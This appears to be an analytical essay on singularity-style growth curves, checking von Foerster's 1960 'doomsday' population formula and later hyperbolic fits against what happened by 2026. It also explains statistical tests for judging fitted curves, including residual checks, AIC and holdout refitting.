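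Bettencourt and colleagues expect a city to run out of resources before its population becomes infinite. The city would then stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation changed the constants in the equation and started a new cycle of growth. The time available for each cycle is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so a larger city has to innovate sooner. They estimate that a large city typically has a few decades. For a city of one million, their approximation gives 50 years if β is 1.1 and six years if β is 1.2, and both values of β are within the range they measured.

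The growth record of New York City is offered as evidence that the cycles shorten. It shows bursts of faster-than-exponential growth separated by brief slowdowns, and a β of 1.09 fits the lengths of the bursts well. At that value, a city ten times as large has only 19% less time for each cycle, so the acceleration is gradual. New York is a single case, and much of its growth came from migration, which cannot add to the world's population.

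The weakest step is treating exponents from comparisons between cities as a law for how one city grows. Most of the data come from a single year, so they do not show how a particular city would change as it grew. Comparisons of energy use between countries have the same limitation.

### From cities to civilizations

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the city equation to a whole civilization to try to explain the Fermi paradox, the lack of any sign of other civilizations in a universe that seems suitable for them. They suggest that digital communication lets people interact as if they lived in one global city, so that β is above 1 for the world as well.

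Such a civilization would need major innovations at ever shorter intervals:

t_cycle ∝ 1/N^(β−1)

Once this interval became shorter than the time people need to innovate, the civilization would collapse or regress, which Wong and Bartlett call "asymptotic burnout". It could avoid this by deliberately giving up unlimited growth. Either way, it would not spread across the galaxy, which would explain why nobody has seen it.

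In their analysis, when β is between 1 and 2, the cycle times add up to infinity, so a civilization could in principle last forever if it never missed an innovation. When β is above 2, the total is finite, and the civilization would need infinitely many innovations by a definite date.

The boundary at 2 is correct if population rises by the same number of people in each cycle. The cycle times then form the series 1, 1/2^(β−1), 1/3^(β−1), ..., which has a finite sum only when β is above 2. If population instead doubles in each cycle, the total is finite for every β above 1. For example, with a β of 1.2 and a first cycle of 50 years, all the later cycles together would last about 340 years.

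Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no evidence yet for the hypothesis beyond its basis in the scaling of living systems and cities. They list the main assumptions, including that the city equation is correct and that it also describes a digitally connected world. The second assumption is weaker because no one has measured β for a civilization, and the only known example gives it little support. World population growth has slowed since the Internet spread, whereas a β above 1 would normally speed it up within each cycle.

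Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to extending the argument from cities to civilizations. They argue that national governments can learn from crises elsewhere and control growth in ways a city cannot. They also argue that the historical examples of collapse, such as Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, were local failures after which other societies took over the people's knowledge and resources. Even among cities, β is not always above 1 for social activity. They cite an exponent of 0.87 for crime in Indian cities, compared with the 1.16 that Bettencourt and colleagues found for serious crime in American ones.

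Their argument about governments is hard to test, and it relies partly on future governments being more capable than past ones. The objection to changing scale is stronger, because it applies even if every measurement of cities is correct.

### How the finite date disappears

A limit on births would be enough to remove the singularity in population. Suppose the growth rate rises as in the 1960 example, with a δ of 0.63, but people cannot have children fast enough for it to exceed 4% a year. Growth would reach 4% in 2000, with a population of 9 billion. Population would then grow exponentially, reaching about 44 billion in 2039, when it would have become infinite without the limit.

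Kremer includes such a limit in his full model. In it, population growth rises with income at first because fewer people die, then falls at high incomes because people have fewer children. As population grows, technology improves faster, until population can't keep pace and income per person rises more quickly. Higher incomes then slow population growth, so the feedback that produces the early hyperbola also ends it, without any shortage of food or energy.

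Data on energy and fertility support this part of the model. Moses and Brown (2003), in *Allometry of human fertility and energy use*, compared about 100 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that

births per person ∝ (E/N)^(−1/3)

A country with eight times the energy use per person would have half the birth rate. The relation accounted for an average of 61% of the variation after ten oil-producing countries were excluded as outliers. American data from 1850 to 2000 gave a similar exponent of −0.31.

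If population growth as a whole followed this relation, and ε were 1.63, δ would be −0.21 instead of 0.63. The growth rate would fall as population rose, so there would be no singularity. This is only a rough comparison, because growth also depends on deaths. The relation also doesn't prove that energy use lowers fertility. In South Korea, fertility halved while energy use per person rose sixfold, but in Cuba fertility fell by a similar amount with almost no change in energy use.

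Harder-to-find ideas have a more complicated effect. Kremer uses a general research equation from Jones's earlier work:

dA/dt = g·N^ψ·A^φ

Here ψ measures how much additional people contribute to research, and φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, a constant number of people cannot keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. In the model where population immediately adjusts to technology, this gives

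δ = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

With ψ at 1, φ at 0 and α at two-thirds, δ is two-thirds. Ideas are harder to find than in the simple model, but this only moves the singularity from 2010 to 2035. To remove it, φ would have to fall to −2, where each doubling of technology would cut a given population's percentage rate of improvement to one-eighth.

Much weaker diminishing returns are enough once births no longer respond to technology. If population grows at a constant rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology settles at

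ψ·n/(1 − φ)

which is ordinary exponential growth. Kremer estimates φ at 0.4 and ψ at 1.2, so population growth of 1% a year would sustain technological growth of 2%. If population stopped growing, technology would continue to improve, but at a falling percentage rate.

Limiting population does not rule out a singularity in technology if φ is greater than 1. Each advance would then make later advances so much easier that technology could become infinite even with a constant number of researchers. Kremer rejects this possibility for the period he studied because growth in income per person did not accelerate enough. It rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. With φ above 1, it should have risen by even more in the twentieth, to over 3.5%, but it did not.

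## The population forecast for 13 November 2026 and its outcome

Any singularity date for a curve of energy use against population has to come from a curve of population over time. The best-known population curve of this kind reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, so anyone can compare the whole forecast with what happened.

### The 1960 fit

Most models of animal populations assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and attract predators. This gives a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. They reasoned that a larger coalition may be better at overcoming hazards, so they assumed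 that the growth rate rises with population.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. The points typically lay about 7% away from it, and the singularity date had a stated error of 5.5 years either way.

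The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke. The stated error range runs from May 2021 to May 2032, so the fit could not identify a particular year, let alone a day. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the title *Doomsday* a "public-relations masterpiece".

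Even the error of 5.5 years is too small, because it measures only the scatter of the points and leaves out the possibility that the curve won't continue. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true of time, but over that 4% the formula takes population from less than three billion to infinity. They also ran the formula backward for fun and calculated that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

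Von Foerster and colleagues challenged both sides of a debate about population growth. Optimists expected technology to feed any number of people, while pessimists expected resources to run out. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, because population had followed the curve through several technological revolutions. But they concluded that people would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

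Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to work by limiting births. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family.

### The dispute with demographers

Umpleby writes in *Papers on World Population* that *Science*, which had published the paper, printed two batches of letters about it in 1961. The critics included the demographer Ansley Coale. Demographers explained population growth through fertility and mortality and assumed that it was basically stable. Von Foerster's side saw growth as unstable and emphasized people's ability to enlarge their resources by communicating. The two sides also disagreed about how to handle the data.

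The formula was fitted to population totals and doesn't account for limits on births. Its growth rate passes 4% a year in 2002, about the fastest that births could plausibly sustain. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, according to the formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. That is shorter than a pregnancy, so the last part of the curve was impossible however much food people had.

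Von Foerster and colleagues replied to Coale in 1961 and published a further response in 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection works out what would happen under stated assumptions, while a forecast also treats those assumptions as likely. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, since it makes the date conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. But the authors also made a forecast, because they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations.

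Von Foerster was not always sure how seriously the debate was meant. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry before it went to print. The historian MacEachern found this in von Foerster's papers (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026).

### The formula and the actual population

The table compares the formula with mid-year United Nations estimates. The last row uses a figure of around 8.3 billion from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Growth rates are annual averages since the previous row.

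| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% higher | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 12% higher | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% higher | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% higher | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% lower | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 38% lower | 4.8% | 1.3% |
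| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% lower | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 98% lower | 60% | 0.8% |

For three decades, the formula's main error was to underestimate population. Umpleby published a letter in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population was about 7% above the curve that year. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, reported that population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to decline around 1993. According to current United Nations estimates, the formula's prediction overtook the actual population in 1993 or 1994.

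Under the formula, the growth rate keeps rising, but the actual rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's during the 1970s. Population stayed above the curve for another two decades only because it had started above it and had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. Someone tracking only total population would therefore have noticed the departure from the formula about twenty years late.

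The formula's good record up to 1990 is also weak evidence for hyperbolic growth. Three billion people growing at a steady 2% a year, the rate recorded in 1960, would have numbered 3.7 billion in 1970, 4.5 billion in 1980, 5.5 billion in 1990 and 6.7 billion in 2000. Steady growth has no singularity, yet these figures are closer to the actual population than the formula's at all four dates.

The forecast fails even allowing for its stated error of 5.5 years. A singularity at the end of that range, in May 2032, would still require more than 30 billion people now.

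### Why growth slowed

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. A column in Jewish World Review puts world fertility at about five children per woman in the late 1960s, 2.7 at the turn of the century and 2.2 now. Population is still growing because people live longer and because the decades of high fertility left many young adults who are now having children.

Several changes contributed to the decline. As child mortality fell, parents needed fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. Rising incomes, schooling for girls and paid work for women made large families more expensive and harder to find time for. Contraception became safer and easier to get, and some Asian governments promoted family planning as a way out of poverty. The importance of each change differs between countries, and their effects are hard to separate because they usually happened together.

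A letter that von Foerster received in November 1960 described part of this mechanism. MacEachern reports that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, had read about the forecast in *Time* and wrote that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could choose how many children to have. She had two teenage daughters, was pregnant again in middle age, and described contraception that was only "half safe". One letter cannot show how common such pregnancies were, but it does show that past growth was a poor guide because some of it came from births that women would have avoided if they could.

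Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy close to what actually happened. Shendruk writes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is the reduction they had called for, and fertility is slightly above two children per woman. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The formula did not, although the paper discussed taxes and laws to limit family size. The paper left out the possibility that fertility could fall so far without a worldwide control mechanism.

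### Forecast or warning

In autumn 2026, Javier Birchenall reassessed the paper in *Science* under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. By Luis Rocha's account, Birchenall recognized the model's originality, early success and eventual failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objects that Birchenall overlooked the paper's humor. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that von Foerster wanted to show that it was hopeless to assume stable growth and to urge people to act before the planet's limits did it for them.

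The paper supports much of this. The exact day was a joke, the date was conditional, and the final part discusses how to prevent the outcome. It was also consistent with von Foerster's work in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Even Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that the forecast assumed no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply.

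Rocha goes further, saying that von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. There is less support for this in the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Napoleon could have predicted the singularity to within 30 years and that they could predict it to within about 10, which is an argument for extrapolating past data. They also expected a control mechanism to be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, and did not suggest that one would emerge by itself. MacEachern, who studied von Foerster's papers, does not think they settle what he intended.

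If the paper was a warning, its authors would not have been embarrassed by the outcome. To succeed, the warning would have had to influence how many children people had, and there is no good evidence that it did. Family planning programs had begun in Asia before 1960, and fertility fell in many countries where few parents could have heard of the paper.

The assumption behind the formula fits the evidence poorly on either reading, because population growth slowed while television, mobile phones and the Internet spread. Communication may well have helped people feed and protect one another, but it also spread knowledge about contraception and examples of smaller families, so it could either speed or slow growth.

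### A singularity that kept moving away

Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052, give or take ten years, shows what happened when researchers refitted the singularity with later data. The basic form of their curve was

N = B / (t_s − t)^z

where B is a constant. The growth rate on this curve is z/(t_s − t), so a later singularity date can be offset by a larger exponent z. If population is growing 2% a year in 1970, a z of 1 gives a singularity in 2020, a z of 1.5 gives 2045 and a z of 2 gives 2070. All three curves have the same population and growth rate in 1970, and only older or newer data can distinguish them.

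Johansen and Sornette found that many combinations fitted almost equally well, so they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and compared the fits. A later date improved the fit to recent centuries but worsened the fit to early ones. Yakovenko later reported exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for these three dates and took them as support for a simple hyperbola. Those exponents are for a world stock market index, with dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060.

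When Johansen and Sornette let the computer choose the date for population, the simple curve gave 2078 with a z of 1.9. Starting from the six billion people of 1999, that curve implies about 13 billion today. They obtained a much closer fit by adding waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches:

N = A + B·(t_s − t)^(−z) + D·(t_s − t)^(−z)·cos(ω·ln(t_s − t) + φ)

Here A, B and D are constants, ω sets the spacing of the waves, and φ shifts them. The typical error fell by about three quarters. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the equation has seven adjustable numbers and the main data set had only 18 points.

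They checked the result by leaving out some of the data. The table shows how the date changed with the last year they included.

| Data up to | Singularity date | z | Years from last data point to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 62 |

Johansen and Sornette considered most of these differences minor and based their range of 2042 to 2062 on them, treating the 1970 result as an exception. But the fitted singularity was about as far away in 1999 as it had been in 1970, which is what we would expect if the growth rate had stopped rising. If the growth rate r and z both stay constant, the fitted singularity is always z/r years away, so its date gets one year later every year.

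They took the slowdown as the start of the transition and compared the world to a spinning coin that turns ever faster until friction stops it. The comparison explains how an accelerating trend can end without anything becoming infinite. It also makes the date very hard to test, because both faster and slower growth would count as support.

Their fit to the Dow Jones stock index, which has a singularity in 2053, is easier to check. It predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although they warned against relying on the extrapolation. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and is still far below 100,000.

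### A peak in 2030

Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that no single hyperbola describes them. He fitted two curves of the same form, each a solution of

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term alone gives exponential growth, and the second alone gives hyperbolic growth. When population is small, the first term dominates, so growth starts out almost exponential and becomes hyperbolic later.

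| Period | T (years) | C (billion person-years) | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to about 1693 | 2,800 | 1,090 | 3130 |
| About 1693 to 2000 | 593 | 263 | 2030 |

If the first curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. The change of curve around 1693 brought the singularity forward by 1,100 years. This seriously undermines the claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted their date to within 110 years. With Yakovenko's data, a forecaster in her time would have seen no sign of the faster growth that produces a singularity in this century.

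Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. That explanation is doubtful for the start of the second period, because coal supplied only about 2% of the world's energy even in 1800. Fossil fuels are a much more plausible explanation for the rapid growth of the following two centuries.

Since population cannot become infinite, he replaced the singularity with a peak:

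N = C / √((t_s − t)² + τ²)

Far from t_s, the constant τ hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. Near t_s, τ keeps the denominator above zero. With τ at 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The curve is symmetrical about this peak, so population falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, about the same as in 1998.

Population has probably passed this predicted peak already. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The World Bank figures show 8.06 billion people in 2023 and 8.14 billion in 2024. With growth of about 70 million a year, they would reach 8.28 billion in 2026. The United Nations figure for 2026 is around 8.3 billion. Only the Census Bureau's projection of 8.2 billion is below the predicted peak.

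The population has exceeded the predicted maximum by 1%, which is a small error for a curve that covers centuries. The predicted date is a larger problem, because there are now about 130 million births and a little over 60 million deaths a year. Births would have to halve, or deaths double, for growth to stop by 2030.

The curve also puts the slowdown too late. Its growth rate peaks at about 1.6% a year in 1998, whereas actual growth peaked at over 2% about thirty years earlier. Yakovenko argues that growth cannot speed up once its timescale approaches a human lifetime, and he calculates a shortest timescale of 64 years. But growth of 2% a year means a timescale of 50 years, so population had already grown faster than this limit allows.

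The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko notes that UN forecasters have been moving the peak earlier, and that a peak in 2030 is roughly compatible with their low scenarios. Further falls in fertility could bring the date forward, but a peak within four years would require a much more abrupt change than any recent trend suggests.

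If population follows the main projection, world energy use would rise from 19 TW in 2025 to about 27 TW at the population peak with an exponent of 1.63, or to about 24 TW with an exponent of 1, with no singularity in either case.

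## How to test a fitted curve

A critic can test a fitted curve in four steps, each of which catches faults that the earlier ones miss. The first is to avoid relying on R² alone, which is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. The second is to check whether two unrelated series would have matched just as well. The third is to compare the curve with other candidate curves, and the fourth is to refit it with some of the data removed or altered.

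### What a high R² leaves out

Correlation can be a misleading measure of fit. Modis points out that a nearly vertical straight line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, though neither describes the other well. Calculating R² from the distances between the points and the curve avoids this problem, but when the data grow a great deal, most of the variation is the overall rise, so almost any curve that rises by about the right amount has a high R².

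The table shows what can happen when someone fits an exponential to the early part of a logistic curve. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the exponential is a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the first five values only.

| Step | Logistic curve | Fitted exponential | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.58 | +3% |
| 1 | 3.03 | 3.00 | −1% |
| 2 | 5.88 | 5.71 | −3% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 10.9 | −2% |
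| 4 | 20.0 | 20.7 | +3% |
| 6 | 50.0 | 74.8 | +50% |
| 8 | 80.0 | 271 | +238% |
| 10 | 94.1 | 979 | +940% |

The exponential fits the first five steps with an R² of 0.9992, but six steps later it is more than ten times too high. Over those first five steps, it is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which means that growth is already slowing. These errors are only about 3%, though, and published estimates of past world population can differ by far more than that, so nobody would see the pattern in real historical data.

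An exponential and a logistic curve can stay close for a long time. When a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is 1/(1 − p) times as high, which makes it 11% higher at a tenth of the ceiling and 100% higher at half. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did, but the exponential failed after that.

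*On Limits to Growth* (1975), an essay by the computer scientist John McCarthy, explains that a model that leaves out a limit fits perfectly until the limit begins to matter, so the early data don't reveal the limit. His example is American beef production from 1870 to 1890, which someone could have extrapolated to a cow a day for every American by 1930. He also distinguishes growth laws derived from a mechanism, such as bacteria dividing, from those simply fitted to data. The choice of a fitted law is partly arbitrary, and he classes exponential curves for energy use as fitted laws.

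The scale used to measure errors can matter as much as the choice of curve. The physicist Tom Murphy, who writes Do the Math, fitted an exponential to American energy use since the seventeenth century. Fitting the logarithms gave growth of 3.0% a year, and the raw values gave 1.8%. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same in 1700 as in 2000, so the long early period has most of the influence on the fit. On a raw scale, the early values are so small that errors in them hardly count. Over a century, growth of 3.0% a year multiplies energy use by 19, while 1.8% multiplies it by 6.

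Murphy also fitted two curves that slow down. On one, energy use levels off at 4.2 to 4.4 TW, and on the other it peaks around 2010 and then falls toward zero as fuels run out. Both matched the recent data equally well, and far better than the exponential did. A low R² is therefore a good reason to reject a curve, but R² hardly helps in choosing between rising curves that both fit well.

### Whether unrelated series would match as well

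Energy use and population both grew for centuries, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. If one series grows 1% a year and another 3%, a log-log plot of the second against the first is a straight line with a slope of about 3, whatever they measure.

Series that wander randomly can also appear related, even without steady growth. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. A standard test at the 5% level should have indicated a relation in about five of 100 pairs, but did so in about three-quarters of them. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain another, the test indicated a relation 96% of the time, and the average R² was 0.59.

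The test fails because successive values of a random walk are close together, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 independent observations. Granger and Newbold calculated that the usual standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6. If the errors in DeLong and Burger's world data behaved the same way, the paper's interval for the scaling exponent would widen from 1.57–1.69 to roughly 1.3–2.0. If population growth is also assumed to be proportional to energy per person, the singularity date could then fall anywhere between about 2012 and 2130. The world data are not random walks of 50 steps, so this only illustrates how large the problem could be.

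One remedy is to plot the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted curve, in order of time. If the curve is right, they should scatter above and below zero with no pattern. The Durbin–Watson statistic summarizes this in a single number:

d = Σ(e_t − e_(t−1))² / Σe_t²

where e_t is the residual at time t. It is about 2 when successive residuals are independent and close to 0 when each is nearly the same as the last. Granger and Newbold concluded that a low d means the equation is wrong, however high R² is.

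A power law fitted to world energy use against population from 1950 to 2000 has an exponent of 1.6 and an R² of 0.96, using one point per decade from the Encyclopédie de l'énergie series and United Nations population estimates. The residuals, in chronological order, are −12%, +1%, +14%, +12%, −1% and −12%. They rise and then fall because energy use grew faster than the fitted line before 1970 and more slowly afterwards. A single exponent is therefore the wrong description of this half-century, despite the high R².

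Another remedy is to compare growth rates instead of totals. In one of Granger and Newbold's examples, a regression of British consumer spending on the money stock and a measure of other spending had an R² of 0.99. When the researcher used yearly changes instead, R² adjusted for the number of variables fell to −0.03, so the regression explained nothing. Yakovenko's population curve has a similar weakness. When he plotted the actual population against his fitted values, the points lay close to the diagonal from 1700 to 2023, but the curve puts the peak growth rate about thirty years too late.

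A regression of growth rates over the five decades of energy data gives a slope of about 6, or about 12 without the 1990s. If the power law were stable, both slopes would be close to 1.6. These results don't rule out an effect of population on energy use, because five decades are very few and lags or measurement errors distort growth rates more than totals. Granger and Newbold warn that using changes does not solve every problem, and suggest fitting both levels and changes.

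A placebo series is the easiest check to explain to someone who finds the original plot convincing. The critic replaces energy use with something that world population could hardly control and repeats the analysis. The American consumer price index, for example, rose from 24.1 in 1950 to 172.2 in 2000. Plotted against world population at the same six dates, the index has a scaling exponent of 2.3 and an R² of 0.96, the same R² as energy use. Nobody would conclude from this that each doubling of the world's population multiplies American prices by five. There are good physical reasons to think that people need energy, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than the fit.

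### Comparing rival curves

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this. For a least-squares fit to n points, it is

AIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + 2k

where SSE is the sum of the squared residuals and k is the number of adjustable numbers, including the size of the random error. The curve with the lower score is preferred. With few points, statisticians add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). The scores are comparable only if every curve uses the same data on the same scale, so the AIC of a fit to logarithms cannot be set against that of a fit to raw values.

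The AIC clearly favors adding waves to Johansen and Sornette's population curve, even though the singularity date on the curve with waves moved later as new data came in. Adding the waves cut the typical error by about three-quarters. On 18 points, that lowers the first term of the AIC by 50, while the corrected penalty for the three additional numbers is only 17. But the AIC assumes that residuals are independent, and residuals from smooth population estimates usually are not, so a curve can get a better score by following them.

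Modis compared an exponential and a logistic curve for American economic output using χ², which divides each residual by its expected error, squares the results and adds them up. The logistic scored 1112 and the exponential 3250. The logistic has one more adjustable parameter, but the difference is far too large to be due to that alone. But a good fit has a χ² close to the number of data points, and the series had only about 80 yearly figures. Either he set the expected errors much too low or neither curve fits.

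The choice of rival curves matters too, because a score can rank only the curves included in the comparison. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared additive and exponential growth using a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior probability for each and updates it with the data. The method selected additive growth even when they gave it a low prior probability. This evidence suggests that modern productivity may grow more slowly than an exponential, which a comparison between only an exponential and a hyperbola could not have shown.

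For long-run history, the most important rival to the hyperbola is a sequence of exponentials. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted 54 estimates of world economic output from two million BC to the present. In his simplest model, output is a sum of exponentials. A slow one dominates at first, and then a faster one that started from a much lower level overtakes it. He also tried a more flexible way of combining two terms x and y:

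C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt. The table compares the two versions.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, flexible | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
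| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum needs a fourth mode with no obvious historical meaning, apparently just to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. The flexible version doesn't need this extra mode. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters, so their AIC scores differ only because the flexible version's squared error is 8.5% smaller. On 54 points, this gives the flexible version a modest AIC advantage of about 5.

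The sum and its flexible version both fit much better than the hyperbola. The average error was 1.8% for the sum, 1.7% for the flexible version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. If the squared errors differ in the same proportion, the sum's advantage is about 185 before the penalty and over 170 after it. But the remaining errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so successive points share the same error, as in the random walks, and the true advantage is probably much smaller.

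Later growth also counts against the flexible version, which Hanson preferred. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and his model predicted that this time would shorten toward 6.3 years. Instead, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

A sequence of exponentials has no singularity date, but it does not rule out a technological singularity. Hanson reasoned that if another growth mode arrived and sped up growth as much as earlier ones had, output would double every one to three weeks. He based this on only three earlier speed-ups, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that an endless series of such modes would lead to a singularity.

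When a curve does have a singularity date, the person fitting it should estimate the date and give an interval. Johansen and Sornette fixed it at several round values because the typical errors of many solutions differed by at most a few percent. A better way is to try every plausible t_s, refit the other numbers each time, and keep all the dates for which

n·ln(SSE/SSE_min) < 3.84

where SSE_min is the smallest squared error at any date. This gives a 95% interval if the residuals are independent. With 18 points, the typical error can be 11% above its minimum before a date drops out, so solutions that differ by a few percent all stay in.

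Fixing the date can also make a chart look more convincing than it should. Researchers often plot history against the logarithm of the years remaining until a chosen date, such as 2050. Hanson notes that plotting growth rates against the size of the economy avoids this arbitrary choice. The resulting plot also looks much noisier, which gives readers a better idea of how uncertain the relation is.

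An interval for the singularity date should allow for uncertainty about the exponent as well. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later fits of von Foerster's equation gave exponents between 0.7 and 1. With population growing 2% a year in 1960, exponents in that range imply a singularity between 1995 and 2010.

### Refitting with less data or different data

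The most demanding test is to hide the data after a cutoff year, fit the curve to the rest and compare its forecast with what happened. The table shows this test for a simple hyperbola, fitted as a straight line through 1/N, where N is population. The populations are 0.61 billion in 1700, 0.9 in 1800, 1.2 in 1850, 1.6 in 1900, 2.49 in 1950, 3.0 in 1960 and 3.7 in 1970. The last column assumes that population kept growing at its average rate from the fifty years before the cutoff. The actual population in 2000 was 6.2 billion.

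| Last year of data | Singularity date | Forecast for 2000, hyperbola | Forecast for 2000, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2017 | 11.2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1950 | 2025 | 7.9 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 1970 | 2025 | 7.9 billion | 5.6 billion |

With a cutoff of 1900, both methods gave very poor forecasts. With a cutoff of 1950, the hyperbola was 28% too high and steady growth was 37% too low, so the hyperbola did slightly better. With a cutoff of 1970, steady growth was clearly better, with an error of 10%. A critic who tried only one cutoff could have reached either conclusion, so it is worth trying several.

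The singularity date barely moved after 1950, even though the forecasts based on it were failing. The date stayed stable because 1/N is large when population is small, so the early points have the most influence on the line. In 2000, an error of 1.7 billion people changed 1/N by only 0.035, while the value for 1700 was 1.64. A good forecast needs a stable date, but stability isn't enough, so the critic also has to check the forecast itself.

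Changing one uncertain data point can move the singularity date by decades. HYDE, a database of past populations, gives a range of 25% either way for 1700. With data up to 1970, raising the 1700 population by 25% moves the singularity from 2025 to 2050, and lowering it by 25% moves it to about 2000. With data up to 1900, the same changes give 2094 and 1962. A critic should vary every point with a known range in this way, and also drop each point in turn. Dropping the 1700 point moves the date only to 2029, so dropping points alone would have missed most of the problem.

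Curves that level off can fail in the same way. In 2012, Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to follow a logistic curve and grow less than eightfold before leveling off. His latest example, an Intel chip, had 3.1 billion transistors. In 2021, Apple sold a chip with 57 billion, about 18 times as many. The fitted ceiling was much too low, though his argument that no exponential can continue forever may still be right.

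### The dispute over long-run growth

Two studies from 2020 applied many of these tests to the long-run growth of the world economy. They tested different claims, and their results conflict less than they appear to. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century. Roodman found a strong tendency for growth to accelerate, with a median singularity date of 2047.

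Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of technology, tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, which would produce a simple hyperbola. He found that the evidence was at least as consistent with a single increase in the growth rate, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. His evidence included archaeological data that economists had probably not analyzed before.

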